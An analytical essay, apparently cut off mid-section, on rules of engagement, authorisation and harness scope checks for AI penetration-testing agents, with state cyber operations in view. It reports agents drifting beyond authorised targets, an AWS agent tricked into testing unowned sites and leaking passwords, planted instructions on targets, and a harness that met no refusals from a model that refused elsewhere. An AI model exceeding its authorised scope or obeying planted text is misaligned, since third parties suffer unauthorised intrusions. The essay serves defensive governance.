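# Rules of Engagement for AI Penetration-Testing Agents as a Model for State Limits on Autonomous Cyber Operations

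## Penetration tests, AI testing agents and state cyber operations

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The system's owner, the client, gives permission and sets limits. The testers then attack the system much as a criminal would and tell the client what worked. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have handed more and more of this work to AI agents, so the limits that clients used to write for people now have to work on software as well. Governments also break into computers, without the owner's permission, and some seem to have started using agents to do it. This raises the question of whether the testers' rules could serve as a model for limits that states accept on their own agents.

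### What happens in a test, and who takes part

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115, divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, before anyone touches a system, the parties agree on rules and goals and management gives written approval. In the discovery phase, which most practitioners call reconnaissance, the testers gather host names, network addresses, staff names and software versions, which they compare with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit a flaw, using it to get in or to gain rights the system should have denied them. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and normally ends in a document that describes each weakness, rates its risk and advises on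 a fix.

Testers return to discovery during the attack phase. Suppose a tester gets into a web server through a default password, finds a file containing the password to a database, and logs in to the database from the server. Neither flaw alone would have given the tester access to the database, and in most tests, testers look for such combinations. Moving from one machine to another inside a network is called lateral movement, and gaining higher rights on a machine is called privilege escalation.

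All this happens on real systems, often ones that people are using, and it can break them. Experienced testers can lower the risk but, as Scarfone and colleagues warn, never remove it. Even the harmless-looking first step, a scan, can slow a critical service when the network is large, much as a deliberate flood of traffic would.

A red team is a group that imitates a real attacker against an organisation that has agreed to it, often to find out whether the defenders notice. The closest equivalent in the NIST guide is "covert testing", which is done without the IT staff's knowledge but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. The organisation has therefore consented, even though its defenders may be surprised.

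A penetration test usually affects third parties as well as the client and the tester, because few organisations own everything their network runs on. For example, a cloud company owns the servers, a supplier runs the payroll software, and employees bring their own phones. The client's permission does not automatically cover any of these. Scarfone and colleagues therefore tell testers who are given a list of addresses to confirm, before they start, that the client controls every public address on it. They also urge extreme caution with active scans for Bluetooth devices, which easily pick up someone's personal device.

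### How an AI testing agent works

An AI testing agent is a language model with tools that plans and carries out steps of a penetration test by itself. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The model uses that output to write the next command, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. Early systems lacked this loop. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how PentestGPT, one of the first, could suggest an attack but needed a human operator to type in the commands and relay the results. Later agents use tools, feedback from the target and a lasting memory to do the operator's work themselves.

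The harness can enforce rules about what an agent may do if every command has to pass through it. It can check the target against a list, record the command, hold it until a named person approves (a human checkpoint), or end the run. An instruction in the model's prompt cannot enforce a rule, because the model may misinterpret it or stop following it after a few hours of work.

ARTEMIS is a good example of the design. Lin, Jones and colleagues built it and tested it on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and they report the results in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and gives jobs to sub-agents with instructions written for each job. A separate module tries to reproduce the sub-agents' findings before submitting them. When a session has run long enough, the system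 summarises its progress, clears the model's working text and continues from the summary. In a comparison with ten professional testers, one version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of them, and nine of its eleven submitted findings were valid. A researcher watched every step of the agents' runs and could end the session, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

In the same experiment, both performance and refusals varied with the harness. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS outscored half of the human testers, while OpenAI's Codex harness beat two of them and a third harness, CyAgent, beat none. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals when running the same Claude model. A rule about models alone would miss these differences. The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton takes a similar view in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which treats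 the combination of model, harness, tools and autonomy as the unit of risk.

A vulnerability scanner runs a fixed set of checks and reports possible flaws. An AI testing agent also exploits the flaws and then decides what to do with the access. Human testers do this too, and agents differ from them in degree. ARTEMIS, for example, ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. It also raised more false alarms than the human testers and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

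A less obvious difference is how well agents keep track of their work. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 42% of 200 failed runs to missing tools or knowledge. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but lost track of the task, for instance by forgetting a password it had found earlier or by committing too soon to one line of attack. A review of 111 studies, summarised in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), found much the same, and it lists authorisation among the things agents lose between stages. That loss deserves more attention than it gets, because an agent that has filed a password under the wrong machine may no longer know where it is allowed to use it.

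### How widely people use these agents, and how capable they are

Adoption figures vary widely depending on who conducts the survey. The security company Intruder surveyed 500 leaders, and 55% reported using AI penetration testing, according to *Quality Isn't The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026). Yet *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October that research by the firm Flashpoint suggests only 25% of security teams have actively deployed AI for any purpose. Both figures can hardly be true of the same population. Cobalt, another vendor, asked a narrower question and found that the share of organisations relying on AI automation alone for testing had dropped by 20 percentage points, to 9%, as *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June. Most likely, many organisations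 use AI somewhere in their testing but few leave the testing to it. A small survey of specialist providers by the industry body CREST also fits this reading. It found that 81% used AI beyond experiments but almost none let it act autonomously, according to *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Governments and AI companies are both putting AI models to use in cyber defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks testing a staging copy of its own research platform with frontier models, and it found and fixed several real faults. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that ordinary models had been refusing many defenders' requests.

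Capability is easier to measure, and it has risen very quickly. AISI measures it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

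On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

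These results make some of the more pessimistic findings above out of date. The review of 111 studies cites a 31% success rate for complete attacks, but that figure comes from a 2025 benchmark, and Deng and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. The new models still have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top class. It is also less clear how the new models perform against alert defenders. For anyone writing limits, the most important detail of the AISI test is probably that it had no planted route, because an agent that finds ways into a network that its designers did not foresee can also find ways out of a test that the client did not think to forbid.

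### Two meanings of "rules of engagement"

In security testing, rules of engagement are the written terms of a single authorised test with a client, a start and an end. NIST's glossary entry, *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, defines them as "Detailed guidelines and constraints regarding the execution of information security testing". It adds that they are set before the test begins and give the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again.

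Scarfone and colleagues supply a template. It calls for:

- the names of everyone on the test team and of the client's key contacts
- the dates and hours of testing, the places the testers may work from, and the equipment and tools they may use
- the systems they may attack and, separately, an "exclude list" of systems they may not
- the activities they may and may not carry out, including whether they may install or change files and what happens to those files afterwards
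- the conditions for halting the test, whom to call when something goes wrong, and how testing resumes
- the handling of data, since the results are in effect a guide to breaking in
- the reports that the client will get, and how often

The leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign the last page to confirm that they understand the scope and boundaries. In current usage, the scope is the set of systems, accounts and times that the permission covers. The exclude list is a deny list of systems that nobody may touch, even if the scope would otherwise cover them. An action limit is a rule on what testers may do to a system inside the scope.

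In the older, military sense, rules of engagement are orders from a government or commander to its own forces on when, where and how they may use force. For example, a ship's captain may have orders to fire only if fired upon, even where the law of war would permit more. In both military operations and penetration tests, the rules let someone with authority decide in advance what people in the field may do, so that they need not ask each time. But the party under attack signs the rules for a penetration test, whereas a military adversary has no part in setting the other side's rules, does not sign them and often never sees them.

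### A standard for autonomous testing

NIST's template dates from 2008 and assumes human testers, who can notice that a server seems to belong to someone else and call to check. The best-known testing manuals, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, the Web Security Testing Guide and the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, make the same assumption. They explain how to test, but not how to keep a self-directing program within its scope, how to stop it, or what to do when text on the target system contains instructions meant to mislead the program.

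In April 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published version 0.1.0 of the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) to address this gap. APTS has 173 requirements, in eight domains, for governing the platform that runs the agent, whether a vendor sells the platform or a company builds it for its own use. It leaves testing methods to the older manuals.

| Domain | Requirements | Matter |
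|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Defining the boundary and holding the agent to it |
| Safety controls | 20 | Limits on damage, kill switches, undoing changes |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approval points, escalation, qualified operators |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | Four autonomy levels |
| Auditability | 20 | Logs and evidence of decisions |
| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Planted instructions, attempts to widen the scope |
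| Supply chain trust | 22 | The AI provider, client data, separation of clients |
| Reporting | 15 | Checking findings and disclosing coverage |

APTS autonomy levels grade how many steps an agent may take between human decisions, from L1 ("Assisted") to L4 ("Autonomous"). OWASP also sorts the requirements into three cumulative tiers. The first has 72 requirements, which together require a platform to stay in scope, stop at once when told to and leave an audit trail. The second brings the total to 157 and adds tamper-proof records and findings that outsiders can verify. The third adds the remaining 16, which are for critical infrastructure and L4 agents.

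APTS is new, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project. No body certifies compliance, and vendors may assess their own platforms. But it deserves attention here, mostly because it breaks the vague demand that people keep control of a hacking agent into specific requirements that engineers can implement and others can check.

### From testing to state operations

In an offensive cyber operation, a state enters, disrupts or damages another party's systems without that party's consent. The techniques are largely the same as in a penetration test. Booz Allen describes an attack cycle of reconnaissance, first access, password theft, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reaching the objective, all of which a penetration tester would recognise. The company also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an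 Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a defence contractor arguing for faster American investment in this field, so its warnings call for some caution, but a move towards autonomous state operations is plausible given what AI models can now do.

States could borrow much from the testers by committing to target lists, deny lists, action limits, human checkpoints and a ceiling on autonomy levels for their offensive agents. But many of the safeguards in civilian testing depend on the client, who says which machines are in scope and which would be dangerous to touch, answers the phone when a server goes down, and reads the logs afterwards. The target of a state operation does none of this, and usually does not know that the operation is under way.

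## Written permission: who can authorise an intrusion

The client's permission decides whether a penetration test is legal. A tester who logs in to a database with somebody else's password commits a crime unless the database's owner has agreed, and someone watching the network could not tell whether the owner had. Lawmakers in most countries have made legality depend on authorisation but have mostly not specified who can give it. This matters a good deal when a network has several owners and the intruder is software.

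### The statutes

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under it, a person commits a crime by obtaining information through intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Other clauses cover damage. Congress defined exceeding access as using permitted access to get or alter information that the person is not entitled to get or alter, but it never defined "authorization".

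In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that department policy let him use only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not broken the CFAA. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and because he was entitled to open the database, his reasons for doing so did not matter.

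By that test, a tester who uses an in-scope account for the wrong purpose may have breached the contract but probably hasn't violated the CFAA. A tester who crosses from an in-scope web server to an excluded payroll server has probably gone through a closed gate. That second conclusion is uncertain because the Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as a login page, count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies, such as a deny list, count too. If only technical barriers count, a payroll server left without a password might have no gate, even if it was on the client's deny list.

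In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done only to find or fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and the CFAA also lets injured companies sue. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, has since drafted a similar promise for firms to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It is meant for people who study flaws in AI systems, rather than those who use AI agents to find flaws in other systems.

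The CFAA also exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so under this law a US government hacker needs the government's permission, not the target's.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is more explicit about who can consent. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent to it from anyone who does. In 1999 the House of Lords read the consent requirement strictly, holding that permission to see one set of data did not extend to similar data. The case concerned an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts and had looked at others.

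The British act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report flaws within set limits. Portugal added a similar defence to its cybercrime law the same month. Such reforms mainly help outsiders who look for flaws uninvited. A firm working under contract still needs consent from the right person.

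### The chain of permission

Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its appointment website with an AI agent. The test is lawful only if each of several permissions is valid.

The hospital owns the assets, but its consent covers only what it controls. Its website probably sends text messages through one company and takes payments through another. XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, a guide from a company that sells such tests, warns that an agent may be able to reach connected services like these. NIST advises checking the client's addresses before the test, but that does not help with a supplier's system that the agent discovers halfway through.

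Somebody then has to sign for the hospital. The head of IT may run the servers but lack the authority to commit the hospital to a contract, or may have authority over the website but not over the laboratory network behind it. Testers see a job title and a signature and can seldom verify the signer's authority from outside, which is one reason to want senior management to sign the rules of engagement.

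If the website runs on rented servers, the hosting company can also decide what testing is allowed. Amazon and Microsoft let customers test their own rented systems without asking first, but forbid some methods, especially flooding a system with traffic. Other providers' policies differ, and XBOW advises clients to confirm permission before testing begins. A provider's general permission does not cover other customers on the same hardware.

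The hospital's contract is with the testing firm, and the NIST template has the firm name the members of its team. The hospital's authorisation is weaker if the firm passes some of the work to a subcontractor, or sends the hospital's data to the AI company whose model drives the agent, because the hospital may never have approved either. The AI company also has its own terms, and its product may refuse a job that everyone else has approved, as Claude Code did in the ARTEMIS experiment.

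The agent's only information about the agreement is what an operator at the firm enters when setting up the run, so one wrong digit in an address can send it to a stranger's computer. Even a correct address can go out of date, since cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. The hospital's permission to attack its server does not extend to another customer's machine that later gets the same address.

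The agent is the last link in the chain of authorisation, and it can move beyond the intended scope without anyone deliberately approving the step. XBOW calls this "authorization drift". It cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organisations reported that AI agents exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally. That figure is for AI agents in general, and testing agents may do better or worse.

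Drift is also hard to prosecute under the statutes, because the American and British offences both depend on what a person intended or knew. If the agent moves from the hospital's website into the payment company's servers overnight, and the operator learns of it from the log the next morning, the payment company has suffered an intrusion it never authorised, but it may be hard to find anyone who committed a crime. An operator who had seen the agent do this before and ran it again would be easier to prosecute. The payment company might still sue, and who pays would then depend on contracts and insurance. But the threat of prosecution, which gives a human tester a strong personal reason to stop at the boundary, does not deter the agent and only weakly deters the people around it.

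### Whether a contract for human testers covers an agent

There is a reasonable case that a client who has authorised a testing firm and its tools has also authorised the firm's AI agent, because the agent is one more tool. Testers have always used automated tools, and the NIST template has a place to list them. A person who starts a scanner is legally responsible for the scan, and the wording of British law, about making a computer perform a function, describes starting an agent quite well.

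Strobes, another vendor, takes the opposite view in its guide *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing*. It says a signed agreement lets human testers do specific things and does not automatically let an agent do whatever it considers relevant. Strobes wants the rules of engagement to list the agent's permissions separately, and says permission from an earlier engagement does not carry over to a new AI-assisted one.

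The tool argument seems right about targets, since a server that is off limits to the firm's staff is also off limits to their software without a new contract. The argument is weaker on methods. Contracts for human testers leave a lot unwritten because the client expects testers to use judgment and ask when in doubt. A client who signed with that expectation did not obviously agree to a program that continues without asking. So the older contract probably makes the agent's presence lawful but does not settle which of the agent's choices the client accepted.

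A human tester who finds a database password on a web server will often try it, and many clients would be disappointed if they did not. Strobes advises that an agent should record the password and stop, because using it is a separate and riskier act that needs its own written authorisation. By default, the company would let agents scan on their own within the agreed addresses, have a person review login attempts and any move to another machine, and ban taking data altogether. The first item on its pre-test checklist is written authorisation that explicitly covers the agent's actions, for which Strobes and the customer are jointly responsible.

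XBOW's advice on contracts goes further into what happens when something unplanned comes up. It recommends that the parties settle:

- which newly discovered attack paths need fresh authorisation
- which repaired flaws the agent may test again by itself
- which outside suppliers' systems the agent must avoid or refer to a person
- who is responsible for the agent's behaviour and for keeping the evidence

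It also warns buyers that a promise to stay within the authorisation is worth little if the product cannot detect or prevent drift.

Both guides come from companies that sell agents and want customers to feel safe using them, so they show what vendors recommend, which may differ from what clients sign. The main point in both is that permission for an agent has to cover in advance what a human tester could have decided on the spot, even though this is somewhat inconvenient for vendors.

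### The Coalfire arrests in Iowa

The best-known failure of written permission involved two human testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. In 2019 the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired their employer, the Colorado security company Coalfire, to test the courts' computer systems and buildings. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) describes paperwork that would have satisfied most testers. The rules of engagement named the Dallas County Courthouse as a site, allowed lockpicking and ruled out significant damage. The client had asked that nobody warn the local police. The testers carried a letter of authorisation, signed by court officials, to show to any officer who stopped them.

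Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the two men set off the courthouse alarm on purpose and waited. Deputies read the letter, and a sergeant telephoned one of the officials who had signed it, who said it covered the situation. At 12:54 a deputy told the men they could go. Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, told them the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and had them arrested for burglary. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and a magistrate set bail at $50,000 each. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and, as KrebsOnSecurity reported, dropped them on 30 January 2020.

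The letter was genuine, and the signatory answered the phone in the middle of the night. But the sheriff objected, with some reason, that the signatory had no power over the building. The state courts hired an outside law firm to investigate. The firm concluded that the courts appeared to have authority over security in the parts of county courthouses that they oversaw, but that it was unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers (Associated Press, 2019). If it did not, the testers may have had valid permission for only part of the building.

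The investigators also found the contract ambiguous on whether the testers could enter after business hours. The rules of engagement allowed physical attacks "during the day and evening", which the testers explained in their filing as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*, the client, the Iowa Judicial Branch, then stated that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. Yet by the testers' account, one of its employees had congratulated them on the morning before the arrests for getting into its headquarters undetected.

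Iowa's chief justice responded with new rules that banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them after hours, required a lawyer to review every testing contract, and required administrators to consult sheriffs and other local officials first. Consulting local officials addresses the actual fault because it brings in the people who own or guard the building, but it also means that more people know about a test that is supposed to be a surprise.

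DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff. According to Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023), the county argued that the state court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned courthouse, so the arrests could not have been unlawful. Leonard still insisted that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The case ended with a settlement on 21 January 2026. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by the testers' lawyer (Diaz, 2026), gives the terms as $600,000 in return for dropping the suit.

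De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The size of the payment suggests that the county doubted it would win. But a settlement is not a ruling, and this one does not establish that a court administrator can authorise an intrusion into a county's building. The client could have asked in advance who owned the building. Because it didn't, two professionals who had done what it asked spent more than six years dealing with the consequences.

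### Cathedral and Anthropic's bug bounty

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for useful reports of flaws in its systems. Anyone may look for flaws under published rules, which replace the signed contract. Testers need not arrange a start date or a call beforehand, and the company may not know who they are until a report arrives.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had used Anthropic's programme to get into the company's business systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records.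 It said that the researchers had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed, and that they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent of its activity and of overstating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, quotes an Anthropic representative as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

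Some of the dispute can be checked against the programme's terms. In the version published in May 2026, which Anthropic reserved the right to change at any time, the company presumes that researchers are acting in good faith if they follow certain guidelines. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They must not read communications or other stored data "unless such access is inadvertent", must report any such access, and must keep no copies. They must also label their web requests with their HackerOne username, which serves roughly the same purpose as the letter the Iowa testers carried.

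Under those terms, Cathedral's permission to start looking seems fairly solid, but its permission to read Slack messages seems much weaker. Proving that a route to the messages exists takes very little reading, and "the absolute minimum" is Cathedral's description of its own conduct. Agents make this harder to judge because the exception for inadvertent access depends on someone's intentions. An agent that opens a chat archive while searching for its next step has in one sense done so deliberately, since it wrote the command, but the people at Cathedral may not have wanted or expected it. Anthropic doesn't specify in its terms which of these matters, and it probably should, since it expects agents to take part in its programme.

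The flaws were in other companies' products, but the guidelines cover testing "Anthropic's systems". A rented personnel database full of Anthropic's records might count as one of those systems, but the software, and perhaps the server, belongs to a vendor that had not invited testing. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, says that Cathedral notified the vendors concerned. Notifying vendors afterwards helps them fix flaws, but it does not establish that they consented to the test. The same report quotes Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, both of which could be true even if Cathedral broke the rules.

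The terms also let Anthropic decide whom they protect. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. A company can hardly keep less discretion when it makes a promise to strangers, but this means that the party with the most reason to be annoyed judges afterwards whether its permission applied. Cathedral is not a neutral witness either, since it sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies and gains from an alarming story. In an ordinary engagement the two sides would have argued about Slack before the test, but under a standing offer they argue about it afterwards in the newspapers.

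### The AWS testing agent and proof of ownership

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers an on-demand testing agent. Customers have to verify that they own a website before the agent attacks it. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Richard Fan, had got the agent to accept and test websites he did not control. Fan also found that the agent sometimes used more aggressive methods than necessary, and that it included users' unredacted passwords in its findings.

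AWS can repair a faulty check, but even a perfect automated test of ownership would only establish control, because it looks for something that normally only the owner could do. A web designer with the right login has control of a client's site, and so does a dismissed administrator whose access the company forgot to revoke, but neither can consent to an attack on it. Iowa's court officials had offices in the Dallas County Courthouse and could no doubt have shown that they had free access to the building, but the sheriff would still have made the arrests.

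When a client hires a firm, the salesperson who meets the client, the lawyer who reads the contract and the tester who looks at the list of addresses each have a chance to notice a problem, such as a target the client doesn't own. A product that anyone can start from a web page relies mostly on a single automated check to catch such problems. If the check fails, the owner of the attacked site has no contract with anyone and no number to call. Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves from such tests and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards.

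The security advisers at IANS recommend reconfirming ownership before every target and every action, and running the check outside the model so that text on a hostile website cannot make the agent skip it. Repeated checks would catch a site that changes hands during a test, but not a customer who controls the site and has no right to authorise the test. To rule that out, someone at the vendor still has to find out who owns the site and ask them.

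## Target lists: how the boundary is written and enforced

Once the right people have consented to a test, someone has to turn their consent into rules that software can apply. A human tester who reads "the public website, but leave the payment pages alone" will mostly know what the client means, but a harness only compares text with text and numbers with numbers. Even a small mistake in the rules can put a stranger's server inside the boundary.

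### What a scope contains

For an AI testing agent, the scope of an engagement usually consists of:

- network addresses, either single ones such as 203.0.113.7 or whole ranges
- domain names such as `www.example.com`, sometimes with a wildcard, so that `*.example.com` stands for every name ending in `.example.com`
- the accounts the agent may log in with
- a time window with a start, an end and a time zone

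The deny list overrides all of these.

Products interpret such entries differently. According to the vendor CodeWall's manual, *Scope Configuration*, `*.example.com` covers the main site as well as its subdomains, and exclusions override inclusions. Another vendor, Oneleet, uses stricter patterns that must match the entire web address, including the port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). A pattern for the main site therefore doesn't cover the same site on port 8443, and a bare path such as `/admin/.*` matches nothing.

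Strict matching is safe for permissions but dangerous for exclusions. If a client enters `/admin/.*` as a permitted path, the agent leaves the admin pages untested, and the client can find the gap in the report. The same entry as an exclusion leaves the admin pages unprotected, and people may not notice until the agent has changed something there. A harness could catch this before the test by warning about any exclusion that matches none of the client's known systems.

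### General permission with exceptions

Most scopes list what the agent may attack and forbid everything else. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security company Praetorian, instead puts all of the client's assets in scope by default, and the client uploads a text file of addresses and host names to exclude.

This approach is defensible because the machines a company has forgotten are often its weakest, and a list written from memory leaves them out. The service also runs continuously, so a list of permitted machines would need constant updating. Praetorian asks for approval before riskier actions, which limits the damage from a bad list.

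But permitting everything except listed exceptions makes the client's omissions riskier. A machine missing from a list of permitted targets just goes untested. If the client forgets to list an exception, the agent may attack a contractor's laptop or a medical device that crashes when scanned. A harness also can't look up "all assets", so even a general permission needs some list of which addresses count as the client's.

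States would face the same choice in drafting a commitment. A promise to spare hospitals and power stations is a list of exceptions, so it leaves open to attack every system the drafters did not think of.

### An instruction in the prompt and a check in the harness

An operator can hold an agent to its scope by writing the scope into the model's prompt, or by having the harness check each proposed action against the scope before running it. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* calls prompts "behavioural controls" and code outside the model "structural controls". It recommends structural controls for high-risk actions that need no judgment, especially where the harm would be irreversible.

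The check in the harness is a short rule:

run(a, t) only if target(a) ∈ A and target(a) ∉ D and s ≤ t ≤ e

Here, a is the action the model proposes, t is the current time, A is the set of permitted targets, D is the deny list, and s and e are the start and end of the time window. If any of the three conditions fails, the harness refuses the action. A can hold pairs of a system and an account, so that the harness also refuses an action that uses an unlisted account on a permitted server.

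Slow actions need a slightly stricter rule, because an attack that starts a minute before the window closes may run for half an hour. If d is the longest time the harness lets an action run, the last condition should be s ≤ t and t + d ≤ e.

A check in the harness is stronger than an instruction in the prompt. Let p be the chance that the model proposes an out-of-scope action at a given step, and q the chance that the harness then runs it. The chance of a breach at that step is p × q. An instruction lowers p, but without a check, q is 1. If p is one in a thousand and the agent issues a thousand commands without a check, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming that the steps are independent. A correct check makes q zero, so the chance of a breach is zero whatever the value of p.

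Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Agentic Security* for any model, even one that an attacker fully controls, because the model can only propose actions. They borrow it from operating system design, where a component called a reference monitor checks every request a program makes. They derive the claim without measuring it, and they assume that every action passes through the check.

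Models choose their output partly at random, so an instruction to stay within the target list can work hundreds of times and still fail the next time. The agent also reads text that an attacker may have written, such as a comment in a file or hidden text on a web page, and that text can contain instructions. If the prompt is the only safeguard, the agent will breach the boundary at least as often as these planted instructions succeed.

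The remaining reason is that long runs fill up the context window, the limit on how much text a model can work with at once. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a window of 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), with fixed instructions taking up 12,000. If each phase of the test adds 28,000 tokens, the window overflows in the seventh phase. In their model, the fixed instructions stay in place and the oldest evidence drops out. The agent would still have the order to stay in scope, but it might have lost an earlier note that a particular server belongs to a supplier.

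Prompts are still useful. An agent with the scope in its prompt wastes less time proposing actions the harness will refuse, and a prompt can cover limits that are hard to express as a pattern, such as "stop if this looks like a hospital". Noumi and colleagues recommend stating the authorised scope in every prompt, partly because AI providers' safety filters may otherwise block legitimate work. But they treat the prompt as a request and don't rely on it alone for anything important.

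### Where the check sits

In Noumi and colleagues' design, the harness logs the request, checks the target against the scope, and then checks how much time the agent has left. It cleans up the command's arguments, rejecting any that contain a second target. It then runs the command with a deadline, logs the result, and returns it to the model marked as data, so that the model is less likely to treat text from the target as an instruction.

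A command can name a permitted server as its target and include a second address among its options. If the agent can write and run its own scripts, the harness may not be able to determine from a script's text what it will contact. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* therefore puts enforcement in both the harness that handles tool calls and the network that carries the traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also wants filters on outgoing traffic, which block connections to forbidden addresses however the agent opened them.

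The source of the rules also matters. AEGIS, a small testing tool, requires the line "authorisation: confirmed" in the settings for a run, according to its *scope and safety* documentation. The line is a useful reminder, but an operator can type it without having asked anyone.

*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes a firmer control, a signed grant. This small file names the client, the operator, the permitted targets, the most serious kind of action allowed and the dates. The harness runs an action only if the signature is valid, the grant is current, and both the grant and the harness's own settings allow the action. The settings can narrow what the grant allows but never widen it, and nothing the model writes during the test can change the grant.

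As dos Santos acknowledges, the current version uses a secret key shared by the client and the testing firm, so a signature proves only that someone with the key made it. The firm could therefore sign its own grant of permission. If only the client held the signing key, as dos Santos recommends, the grant would restrain the firm as well as its agent.

Tests of this design on NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos develops, revealed a fault. The software rejected altered grants and wrong keys, flagged an expired grant, and dropped a host that the grant did not cover. But when the run's main target lay outside the grant, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The check applied to the agent's scope but not to the target the operator had entered at the start, so a mistyped address could lead to a scan of a system outside the grant. Dos Santos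 also compared four other research systems, including PentestGPT, and none was claimed to enforce a signed scope.

### What the check depends on

The check guarantees that target(a), the harness's best estimate of where an action will land, is in A. If the estimate is wrong, the harness can follow the rule and still attack the wrong machine.

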